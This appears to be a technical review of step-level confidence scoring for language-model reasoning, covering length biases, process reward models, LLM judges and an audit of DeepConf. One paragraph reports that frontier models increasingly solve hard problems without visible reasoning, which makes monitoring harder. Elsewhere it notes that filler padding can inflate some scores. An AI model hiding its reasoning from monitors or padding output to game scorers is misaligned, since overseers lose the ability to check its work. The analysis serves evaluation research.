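Mavi and colleagues also set each threshold to catch 90% of the wrong responses and measured how many correct ones it flagged by mistake. With step scores, the regression model's false alarm rate fell from 44% to 31% on GSM8K and from 73% to 17% on CoQA. Despite its AUROC of 0.880, GPT-4.1 mini could catch at most 81% of the wrong GSM8K solutions without flagging every solution, presumably because it gave the other 19% its highest confidence.

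The researchers attribute the fall in self-certainty on GSM8K to the calculator, whose results alter the model's responses at each step and so distort its token probabilities. They suggest the activation classifier avoids this because it uses only the hidden state at the final token. But random distortion would move the AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.395 is well below that, so something reversed the ranking and wrong solutions tended to get higher self-certainty than right ones.

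The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 mini got worse. The model may judge a finished solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, which would help less with an intermediate formula.

Some of the regression model's gain may come from more training labels. A 13-turn conversation provides one label for a whole-response scorer and 13 for a step scorer. Self-certainty needs no training, so extra labels can't explain its gain on CoQA.

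### Single turns or whole conversations

The CoQA comparison may also mix two units, turns and conversations. The model answered 81.2% of turns correctly, but only 16.1% of its conversations were entirely correct. Mavi and colleagues don't state whether they tested the step scores against turn labels or combined them and tested them against conversation labels. If they used turn labels, the regression model's 0.689 measures how well it finds conversations that contain a mistake, while its 0.952 measures how well it finds the mistakes themselves. The difference between them then wouldn't show that step scoring is better.

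If the 17% false alarm rate applies to conversations, the system flags about one flawless conversation in six. If it applies to turns and false alarms are independent, a flawless 13-turn conversation has a 91% chance (1 − 0.831¹³) of at least one flag. In that case, the flags, treated as a yes-or-no score, would have an AUROC of 0.87 for separating wrong turns from right ones, but only 0.54 for separating 13-turn conversations with one mistake from those with none.

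For GSM8K, the researchers also tested both kinds of score against the same label, which was whether the final answer was right.

| Scorer | AUROC, whole | AUROC, steps | ECE, whole | ECE, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.560 | 0.559 | 0.317 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, prompted | 0.590 | 0.669 | 0.291 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 0.895 | 0.662 | 0.088 | 0.280 |
| Regression model | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.075 | 0.144 |
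| Self-certainty | 0.658 | 0.342 | 0.219 | 0.320 |
| Activation classifier | 0.605 | 0.738 | 0.339 | 0.279 |

On this label, step scoring raises the regression model's AUROC by only 0.003, compared with 0.064 on the earlier label, and almost doubles its ECE. The model's false alarm rate still falls, from 44% to 37%. GPT-4.1 mini reading the whole solution has the highest AUROC. Step scoring still clearly improves the activation classifier and the prompted Llama model, so how much it helps depends on the evaluator.

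On a private set of questions about clinical notes, the regression model's step scores had an AUROC of 0.940. The researchers give no whole-response result for comparison.

### A minimum of the wrong quantity

Mavi and colleagues define pᵢ as the probability that step i is wrong. They want to flag a response if any step exceeds a threshold, and propose to do this with

p = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

This formula does something else. Suppose four steps have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The minimum is 0.05, so the response passes despite its third step. To flag it, one needs the maximum error probability, 0.80, or equivalently the minimum confidence. With confidence cᵢ = 1 − pᵢ, the two are related by

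min(c₁, …, cₙ) = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₙ)

The published formula probably confuses confidence with error probability. As printed, it scores a solution by the lowest error probability among its steps, so one good step would be enough to rate the whole solution as likely correct. The regression model could hardly have reached an AUROC of 0.872 for final answers that way. The case is less clear for self-certainty. The lowest error probability tends to fall as steps are added, so the printed formula would rate long solutions as the most likely to be correct. Since longer GSM8K answers are more often wrong, this could push an AUROC below 0.5, but the published results don't show whether it did.

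Even the minimum confidence is not the probability that the whole response is right. If five steps each have a 90% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while the minimum is 0.90. More generally,

1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

The minimum is therefore the highest estimate of a response's correctness that is consistent with the step confidences. It is exact only if every response that contains a mistake has one in its lowest-confidence step.

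Scoring all the reasoning so far, rather than each step alone, avoids this problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines the error probability at step t as the chance that the reasoning through step t contains an error. Later steps can't undo an earlier error under this definition, so the true probability never falls. It reaches its maximum at the last step, where it covers the whole response.

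The choice of rule for combining step scores may matter little in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found marginal differences between using the minimum, the mean, the product and the last step's score, with the minimum slightly ahead. They trained their step scorers on the assumption that every step after a mistake is also wrong, which would make the last and lowest scores similar.

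### Step scores and the number of steps

Mavi and colleagues didn't measure whether their scores depend on the length of a response or its number of steps. On CoQA, the number of turns alone could strongly predict whether a conversation contains an error. If each turn has an independent 81.2% chance of being right, 35% of 5-turn conversations have no errors, compared with fewer than 2% of 20-turn ones. A score that simply fell with each turn could therefore separate flawed conversations from flawless ones without using any information about whether the answers were right. If the CoQA results are for whole conversations, a baseline that counts turns would show how much of the 0.952 comes from the number of turns.

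Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the number of steps. They trained four scorers from the same base model. Two were classifiers that output a number, one for the whole solution and one for each step. The other two wrote out a check before giving a verdict, one on the whole solution and one step by step. On mathematics, the step classifier beat the whole-solution classifier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, the two classifiers were about equal, and the best of the four scorers was the one that wrote out a check of the whole solution.

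The researchers then sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups, from one or two steps up to 14 or more. Both step scorers got considerably worse relative to the whole-response scorers as the number of steps grew. The researchers attribute this to the same build-up of chance errors that lowers the minimum step score in long traces. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors on individual steps, the expected squared error of a step scorer's log score grows at least linearly with the number of steps. For whole-response scorers, this error stays below a constant, but only under an assumption about the variance of their errors, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

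Training data may explain part of the decline. The researchers discarded any written check that disagreed with the known labels, and long solutions were the hardest to check correctly step by step. This left the step-by-step checker with 94,156 training examples, in which long solutions were underrepresented, compared with 171,780 for the whole-solution checker. Across subjects, the step-by-step checker's advantage over majority voting shrank as solutions got longer (a correlation of −0.608). The correlation was close to zero (−0.058) for the step classifier, which didn't depend on written checks.

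### Right answers from wrong steps

Mavi and colleagues found a right answer that followed from flawed steps in 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases. In one problem about the ages of two people, the model assumed that they were 5 and 15, which the problem didn't state. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages.

With step scores, the regression model flagged 60% of these cases, compared with 37% with whole-response scores. The rate also rose for the prompted Llama model, self-certainty and the activation classifier, but fell from 50% to 30% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers don't give false alarm rates for this test. A scorer that flags more responses of every kind would also flag more of these.

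The figure of 60 is hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy of 65.6% for final answers and 47.6% at the step level. If 47.6% is the share of solutions without a flawed step, at least 18% of solutions, or about 158 of 879, must have a correct answer but a flawed step. The 47.6% may instead refer to individual steps, or the figures may come from different samples.

A response with a flawed step can still reach the correct total. Whether it counts as a failure depends on how it is used. A student learning from the working needs to know about the flawed step, but flagging it is a false alarm for someone who only wants the total.

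A model may sometimes produce the correct answer without deriving it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to a correct answer the previous steps don't support. When the researchers had models give only a final answer, the correct answer was often among the most likely candidates, especially for problems where such jumps had occurred. They consider memorisation from training a significant cause of these jumps.

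A model can also make a mistake and recover. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, contained a wrong step but ended in a right answer. The step scorers did particularly badly on these. Increasing the base model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the whole-response scorers but made the step scorers worse, possibly because the larger step scorers had learned more thoroughly that nothing after a mistake can be right. The whole-response scorers used the intermediate steps rather than just recognising correct answers, since their performance dropped when the researchers replaced those steps with steps from other solutions.

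Reasoning models often recover from wrong steps in their long traces. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which earlier steps each step relied on in traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Of the wrong steps, 14.4% led to a wrong final answer, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and 6.0% contributed to a right answer. A rule that judges a trace by its worst step would therefore reject many traces with correct answers.

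The share of unused mistakes may be somewhat overstated, because a missed connection between steps can make a wrong step look unused. A language model labeled these connections, and its F1 score against human annotations was 0.646.

### Steps that an evaluator can't see

An evaluator can score steps without token probabilities. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that uses only the written trace. Models corrected themselves up to 13.5% more successfully when told which steps looked weak than when given feedback on the answer alone.

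Every such method needs the model to write down its steps. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute reported that these include mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. Evaluators could still score the turns of a conversation or the formulas sent to a calculator, because those have to appear in the text. But they could score a mistake made between visible steps only through its effect on what the model wrote afterwards.

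## How the length of a step changes its score

Steps that appear in the text can be from a few words to a whole paragraph long. When each step is scored separately, its score can still depend on its length.

### One uncertain token at the start of a step

While studying how to choose training data, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that scores depend on step length (*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*). A common method collects several solutions to each problem and keeps those with the highest average log-probability under the model to be trained, on the theory that these suit it best. Four larger models each wrote five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, and the small model Qwen3-4B-Base scored all 16,000. The solutions with the highest averages had clearly longer steps. Nearly all the solutions were correct, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

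Wang and colleagues trace the effect of length on a step's score to the step's first token, which usually has a low probability because the reasoning can branch there. In one of their examples, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered." has an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step that also starts with "But again" averages −0.41. The word "But" had a very low probability in both steps (about 0.1% and 0.4%), but in the longer step it is averaged with 66 other tokens.

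Suppose a step opens with a token of probability 0.1, and every later token has a probability of 0.95.

| Score | 5-token step | 50-token step |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean without the first token | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The temporal logic method scores each step by its arithmetic mean, so with a threshold of 0.80 it would flag the short step and pass the long one.

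The same bias affects whole traces. A 1,000-token trace averages −0.50 if it consists of 200 of these short steps and −0.10 if it consists of 20 of the long ones, so comparing only traces of equal length wouldn't remove the bias. Local LP, a method that Wang and colleagues tested, averages the log-probabilities within each step and then averages the results, weighting each step equally. It also favoured solutions with long steps, because the step averages already contain the bias.

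The first token accounts for only about a third of the difference between the two "But again" steps. Without it, they would average −1.51 and −0.33. The second token of the short step was improbable too. Wang and colleagues leave open whether there are deeper causes.

### Correcting for the opening tokens

The simplest correction leaves the first token of every step out of the average. This also discards whatever those tokens reveal about the model's uncertainty, so Wang and colleagues propose a regression as an alternative:

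s = β₁f + β₂d + γZ

Here s is the average log-probability of all tokens in the solution, f is the average for the first token of each step, d is the average for all other tokens, and Z is the number of steps divided by the number of tokens. The corrected score is s − γZ. In the example above, Z is 0.2 for the trace with short steps and 0.02 for the trace with long ones. With γ = f − d = −2.25, both traces get a corrected score of −0.05.

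In the real data, γ was −0.68 for all solutions combined. Shortening steps from 20 tokens to 10 raises Z by 0.05, which lowers the average log-probability by 0.034. This is the same as reducing every token's probability by about 3%.

Wang and colleagues then added total length to the regression and found that its contribution was about two orders of magnitude smaller than that of step length. But the regression could hardly have found anything else, because the average log-probability is exactly

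s = Zf + (1 − Z)d

Once f, d and Z are known, total length adds no information about the score. It could still affect the score by changing d, and Wang and colleagues found that tokens late in a response are more probable than early ones.

Their comparison of selected and rejected solutions is better evidence. Longer solutions tended to have higher averages, yet the selected ones had about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400, so something outweighed the effect of total length. Step length is a likely cause, but the solutions with the highest averages came mostly from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That model writes long steps, but a Qwen model may also predict its text more easily for other reasons.

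Training on solutions selected by corrected scores raised accuracy over Local LP by an average of 6.28 percentage points when first tokens were left out and 9.08 points with the regression, across four models and two datasets. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.6% with Local LP, 73.2% with a random selection and 80.0% with the highest corrected scores. Training on the solutions with the lowest corrected scores gave 77.4%. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from no longer favouring long steps, rather than from ranking solutions by corrected score. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the correction helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

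### Reward models that favour longer steps

A process reward model is a network trained on labelled solutions to score each reasoning step. It typically reads the problem and the solution so far, and its score is the probability it assigns to the label "correct" rather than "incorrect". Like stated confidence, this score isn't an average over tokens, but the network can still learn to favour long steps.

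*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length by making steps longer without changing their content. The researchers either repeated a step or had DeepSeek-V3 reword it at greater length, with instructions to keep any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% kept their meaning. The reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. This is more direct evidence of length bias than the data selection experiment, where long and short steps also differed in content.

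Their correction has three parts: a length penalty, a second network that estimates the bias, and joint training of the two networks. The corrected score of a step is

r* = (r − c) × B − α × ℓ

where r is the original score, ℓ is the number of tokens, and B is the estimated bias, between 0 and 1. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction.

To make the second network respond to length rather than meaning, Zheng and colleagues replace each token in its input with a random one from nearby in the vocabulary list and train its output to correlate with length. In joint training, they give the reward model a penalty that grows with the square of its own correlation with length. They also train both networks on the correctness labels so that the scores remain useful.

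For example, let c be 1.1 and α be 0.0001. A 20-token step has r = 0.80 and B = 0.50, and a padded 60-token version has r = 0.85 and B = 0.65. The padded version has the higher original score. The corrected scores are −0.152 for the short version and −0.169 for the padded one, so the correction reverses the order.

Zheng and colleagues found the method robust to the choice of c, and a value of 1.1 generally worked well. The best value still varied with the model that wrote the solutions. It was 1.1 for Llama 3 70B and 0.7 for the smaller MetaMath-Mistral-7B. With c at 0.7, a larger B raises the score of any step whose original score is above 0.7, so that part of the formula increases the score for estimated bias instead of removing the bias.

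Reducing the correlation between a step's length and its score towards zero can also remove useful information, since Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

They tested the method by having the reward model choose one of 16 solutions to each problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. These are the results for solutions from Llama 3 70B, with the average length of the chosen solutions. GSM-Plus is a set of altered GSM8K problems.

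| Correction | MATH-500 accuracy | Length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Penalty and bias estimator | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Both, with joint training | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

Half of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other half, so a scorer that stopped favouring padding would choose shorter solutions without choosing better ones. Accuracy is therefore more informative than the drop in length, and the length penalty alone did not improve accuracy on MATH-500. Another table in the paper even puts accuracy at 43.2% with the penalty alone.

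The gain in accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the solutions. On MATH-500 it was 5.2 points for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, but only 0.2 for MetaMath-Mistral-7B. When Zheng and colleagues applied the penalty and bias estimator to another reward model, EurusPRM, accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral's solutions fell from 43.2% to 42.0%.

Too strong a penalty lowers accuracy. With α at 0.1, the average length of the chosen Llama solutions fell to 223 tokens, and accuracy fell to 38.8%, compared with 44.8% without the penalty.

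### A judge that marks long steps down

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) found a bias in the other direction when they had GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5.4-mini) rate 594,690 steps as sound or unsound. The steps came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step. The gap in this table is the share of steps that the model rated sound minus the share that people rated sound.

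| Step length (characters) | Steps | Sound, people | Sound, GPT-5-mini | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

The 188 steps longer than 500 characters have about the same gap as the steps in the last row. The model's strictness jumps at about 200 characters and then stays level, so a penalty or bonus proportional to length would fit this pattern badly.

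A step's position affects its score at least as much as its length does. GPT-5-mini was slightly too lenient in the first fifth of a solution, with a gap of +2.7 points, but the gap fell steadily to −32.2 points in the last fifth. Long steps tend to come late, so if most steps above 200 characters were in the last fifth, position alone could explain their 30-point gap.

The gap also depends on the type of step. In the last fifth, it was −12.0 points for steps that set up equations, −34.4 for computations and −43.9 for restatements. Short steps can be marked down too, since a restatement can be as short as "Thus the answer is 42".

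On a sample of 1,000 steps, the model's rating errors correlated at −0.25 with position and only −0.03 with length. There could still be a real penalty on long steps, because only 3% of all steps exceed 200 characters, too few to affect the overall correlation much. Separating the effect of length from that of position would require comparing long and short steps of the same type at the same position. Murugaboopathy and colleagues break the gap down by type and position together, but not by length and position.

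They correct the model's ratings by comparing them with human labels, describing the differences in plain language, and including this description in the prompt when the model rates new steps. This doesn't change the model or adjust its scores directly. They told GPT-5-mini that it had rated 83.1% of steps as correct when the true figure was 91.3%, and that it was too strict with computations, checks and later steps. To limit the damage from a bad correction, they skip models whose overall gap from the human labels is small or statistically uncertain, and they discard the new ratings if the gap doesn't narrow on a fresh labelled sample.

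On 1,000 steps, the overall gap shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9 and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. The model wrongly rejected 76 sound steps, down from 144. It caught 17 of the 84 unsound steps, down from 18, but the F1 score for unsound steps still rose from 0.146 to 0.192 because it rejected fewer sound steps.

The judge became more lenient but barely better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. On a subset with equal numbers of each, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%. Calling every step sound would have been right for 91.6% of the full sample but would have caught no mistakes. Giving the model only its overall gap worked about as well as giving it the full message.

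The message contains nothing about length, and the results don't show whether the gap for long steps narrowed. The results for position suggest that some of that gap may remain. For steps in the second half of a solution, the gap narrowed from 18.4 points to 8.5, while the gap for steps overall was near zero.

### Why one correction can't serve every scorer

Either correction could increase the error if applied to the wrong scorer. Subtracting a length penalty from GPT-5-mini's ratings would lower its ratings of long steps, which are already below people's ratings. Asking a process reward model to be lenient could make its scores less accurate, since *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The paper attributes these high scores partly to the models' training data, in which correct steps can outnumber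 incorrect ones even in solutions that fail.

Prompted judges also differ in how their scores change as the work progresses. GPT-5-mini became stricter as solutions went on. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a Nemotron model judged unfinished runs of a coding agent every ten steps, and its scores became too high as the runs grew longer. Both results concern progress through a run or solution, not the length of individual steps.

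Two scores computed from the same token probabilities can have opposite length biases. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) describes a step score that uses the lowest token log-probability instead of the average. Like the minimum over a whole trace, this score tends to fall as length increases. The regression that Wang and colleagues fitted to averages would be the wrong correction for it.

A correction written for one model may not suit another of the same kind. Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave the message written for GPT-5-mini to GLM-5.2, a judge already close to the human rate. Its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.5%, but its overall gap widened from 1.4 to 2.3 points. A developer therefore needs to find the direction of the bias before choosing a correction. Lengthening steps without changing their content, as Zheng and colleagues did, measures the bias more directly than comparing naturally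 long and short steps.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Dividing the same text into steps differently can also change the step scores. *PDCR* (2026) describes three ways to divide text: training the model to write explicit markers such as "Step 1", splitting where its confidence in the next token changes, and applying simple rules to the text. Rules are the most common. *PACR* (2025), for example, starts a new step at every line break or full stop followed by a space, and joins any fragment shorter than five tokens to the step before it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits at blank lines, a common default, and notes that researchers have done little to validate such choices.

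For token-based scores, step boundaries determine which tokens are averaged together and which count as opening tokens. In a paragraph of five 10-token sentences, where each sentence's first token has probability 0.1 and the rest have 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.76. Leaving out the first token of each step raises the mean to 0.95 if every sentence is a step, but only to 0.79 if the whole paragraph is one step, because four of the five low-probability tokens remain.

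Wang and colleagues split solutions into steps at full stops, at blank lines and with NLTK, a language-processing tool. Solutions with high average log-probability had longer steps under all three methods. This bias was largest with full stops, probably because uncertain tokens are concentrated at the start of sentences.

Step boundaries determine how much text a judge has to approve at once. Joining two 150-character steps would create a 300-character step, which falls in the range where GPT-5-mini was strictest. This would be a simple way to test whether length or position causes the strictness. If length does, joined steps should fail more often than expected from their separate parts, but if position does, joining them should make little difference. The comparison would need to account for the fact that a joined step is unsound if either part is.

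Some tasks have built-in step boundaries, such as the conversation turns and calculator calls used in stepwise failure detection, but the resulting steps also vary in length. Cutting the text after a fixed number of tokens would make every step equally long, but many cuts would fall in the middle of a sentence or calculation. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that awkward cuts can lead reward models to penalise valid partial steps.

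## The least confident window and the length of the trace

A fixed-size window that slides along the trace one token at a time makes every segment equally long, regardless of where sentences end. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such windows in DeepConf, which scores a trace by its least confident window. They report large gains on competition mathematics. A later audit, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that in one small model this score mostly measured the trace's length.

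### How DeepConf scores a trace

At each position i, DeepConf first computes the confidence value that Liu and colleagues later used in NeuralConf, based on the 20 most likely next tokens:

Cᵢ = −(1/20) × Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

If the top candidate has a probability of 0.999 and the other 19 share the rest equally, Cᵢ is 9.4. It falls to 3.5 if the top candidate's probability is only 0.5. Cᵢ is not a probability, has no upper limit, and doesn't depend on which token the software picks.

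At each position, the method then averages these values over a window of the most recent 2,048 tokens, and the lowest average is the trace's score. Fu and colleagues argue that an average over the whole trace can hide a stretch where the reasoning breaks down and the model keeps writing words such as "wait" and "however". They also test the average of the lowest 10% of windows, and a tail score that averages only the final 2,048 tokens of the trace.

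DeepConf uses these scores to choose among many traces for the same question. In its offline mode, the model finishes all the traces, typically 512. DeepConf then keeps the 10% or 90% with the highest scores and takes a vote among them, weighted by confidence.

The online mode saves tokens by stopping traces early. The model first completes 16 warm-up traces, which set a threshold. In the stricter setting, the threshold is the lowest score among the top 10% of these traces, which is only one or two of them. The software stops any new trace as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. It also stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

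### Accuracy and token savings

The best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, achieved with GPT-OSS-120B using the tail score. The lowest window reached 98.0%, a plain vote over 512 traces reached 97.0%, and a single trace reached 91.8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the tail score's gain over the plain vote is less than one problem, averaged over 64 repetitions.

The table shows offline accuracy when DeepConf keeps the top 10% of 512 traces. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

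| Model and benchmark | Plain vote | Whole-trace average | Lowest window | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
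| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Filtering by the least confident window is, on average, only 0.5 points better than filtering by the whole-trace average, which it was meant to improve on. Its results are less erratic, though. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-120B, filtering by the whole-trace average loses more than 12 points, while filtering by the least confident window loses less than one.

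The gains come from discarding traces. Weighting each trace's vote by the confidence of its least confident window, without discarding any traces, left average accuracy at 83.0%, and keeping the top 90% raised it only to 83.1%. Keeping the top 10% improved on the best plain vote in 12 of 20 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark and did worse in the other eight, by up to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute these losses to cases where the highest-scoring traces agree on a wrong answer.

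The largest token saving was 84.7%, for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025 in the strict online setting. Accuracy there was 97.9%, against 97.1% for the plain vote. But part of the saving comes from ending the sampling once the votes agree, while the plain vote always used all 512 traces. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping individual traces early saved 30% of the tokens, and adding the agreement rule raised the saving to 67%. For DeepSeek-8B on the same benchmark, the savings were 57% without the agreement rule and 78% with it.

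Fu and colleagues compared several confidence scores with each other and with the plain vote, but not with a filter that keeps the shortest traces. The missing comparison matters because shorter attempts at the same question are more often right.

### Comparing the score with length

Pragna Mallappa made this comparison in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. The model wrote 16 traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K, or 8,000 traces in total.

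The main measure is an AUROC computed for each problem and then averaged, so it compares only traces for the same problem. This stricter test probably explains why length predicts errors less well here than in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which compares traces from easy and hard problems with each other. Mallappa also left out traces that hit the token limit.

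To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracts each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the trace length. Mallappa then fits a single slope across all problems to predict the score from length, subtracts the prediction, and computes the AUROC from the remainder. Suppose the lowest window scores 15.0 in a correct trace of 3,000 tokens and 14.4 in a wrong trace of 6,000 tokens. The raw score ranks them correctly. But if the fitted slope predicts that doubling the length lowers the score by 0.69, the longer trace scores 0.09 higher than predicted relative to the shorter one, and the corrected score ranks the wrong answer first.

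| | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of trace length | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| AUROC of the lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| AUROC of the lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| Rank correlation of the lowest window with length | −0.53 | −0.75 |
| Problems with both right and wrong answers | 31 | 96 |
| Answered traces shorter than the window | 44% | 75% |

Choosing the shorter trace works better than DeepConf's score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. With length removed, the score is no better than chance on either benchmark. The 95% interval on GSM8K runs from 0.463 to 0.575, which is consistent with at most a weak signal. On MATH500 it runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the 31 problems are too few to rule out a moderately useful signal.

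Removing length can remove real information, as with the counts of hedging words. The AUROC alone therefore can't show whether length itself lowers the score or whether bad reasoning both lowers the score and lengthens the trace. Mallappa's next experiments address this by following the score within a single trace.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

If confidence values were independent from one token to the next, averaging them over a 2,048-token window would divide the standard deviation by √2048, or about 45. A standard deviation of 4 between tokens would become about 0.09 between windows. All the windows would then have almost the same average, so the lowest average would hardly depend on the number of windows in the trace.

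Real confidence values drift slowly rather than varying independently from token to token, so a stretch of low confidence can last for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Averaging over 2,048 tokens removes the rapid variation but keeps most of this drift. In a longer trace, confidence has more time to drift to a new low. Because the score is the minimum of these averages, it tends to fall with length even if the reasoning gets no worse.

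Mallappa measured the drift with a power spectrum, which splits a signal into waves of different periods and shows how much of the variation each contributes. Independent values would give a flat spectrum. In the model's traces, power fell steadily as frequency increased, with slopes between −0.68 and −0.80 on logarithmic axes. These are close to the slope of −1 for 1/f noise, in which slow changes dominate.

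A test on growing prefixes measured how much the score falls within the same trace. In traces of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest window score fell by an average of 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K when the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Some fall is inevitable, since extending a trace can lower its minimum but never raise it. Two altered copies of each trace help to show what determines the size of the fall.

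The first copy of the trace has the same confidence values in random order, which removes the slow drift. On MATH500, this shuffling shrank the fall from 0.74 to 0.15, so most of the fall depends on the order of the values rather than on how low individual values are.

Mallappa made the second copy by breaking each trace's confidence signal into waves, shifting each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adding the waves back together. The result drifts as slowly as the original, but its low points no longer coincide with any difficulty in the reasoning. The score still fell, by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, which is more than in the real traces. Slow drift can therefore produce the whole effect without any breakdown in the reasoning.

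Among correct MATH500 traces, longer ones also tended to have lower confidence in their least confident window (rank correlation with length −0.50). Average confidence over the whole trace was almost unrelated to length (−0.08).

This explanation covers less of the GSM8K result. Three-quarters of the answered traces there are shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they have only one window, and their score is their average confidence rather than a minimum over many windows. Yet average confidence also fell with length among the correct GSM8K traces, with a correlation of −0.50. The longer traces must contain a larger share of uncertain tokens, and the experiments on drift don't explain why.

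### A penalty for length that padding can reverse

Scoring traces by their least confident window makes naturally long ones look less confident, whereas averaging makes traces padded with filler look more confident. The direction of the length bias depends on both the formula and what the extra tokens contain. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a confidence measure called TokenProbe fell as responses got longer in five reasoning models with up to nine billion parameters (correlations from −0.227 to −0.415). The extra tokens in the long responses mostly had low confidence, so they were not filler.

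Padding could still raise DeepConf scores. *U-Space* lists DeepConf among the scores that move towards the filler's value when uninformative text lengthens a trace. The effect on the lowest window should depend on where the filler appears. Suppose the weakest 2,048 tokens have an average confidence of 12, and filler tokens have a confidence of 18. Adding 3,000 filler tokens at the end of the trace leaves the lowest window at 12, but inserting one after every original token raises the average of that stretch to 15. In a trace shorter than the window, filler raises the score wherever it appears.

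A developer correcting DeepConf for length would therefore face two errors with opposite signs. A bonus for long traces would offset the drift, but it would also give padded traces a second advantage.

### The signal that length doesn't explain

The spectrum contains some information about correctness. Incorrect traces had a larger share of their variation in rapid fluctuations, with periods of two or three tokens. Treating less fluctuation in this band alone as higher confidence gave an AUROC of 0.62 on MATH500 and 0.61 on GSM8K. Correct traces had more variation at a period of about 18 tokens, which gave AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.57. Eighteen tokens is about the length of a short sentence or a line of algebra. Mallappa suggests that correct reasoning may have a steadier rhythm, but didn't test the idea.

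Much of the signal in the rapid fluctuations overlaps with length. With length removed, their AUROC was 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K, and the interval for GSM8K (0.494 to 0.599) includes chance. With length removed, a classifier trained on the strength of several frequency bands still had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K, and the interval excludes chance. Its AUROC on MATH500 was only 0.509. Adding the rapid-fluctuation score to length didn't improve on length alone on either benchmark.

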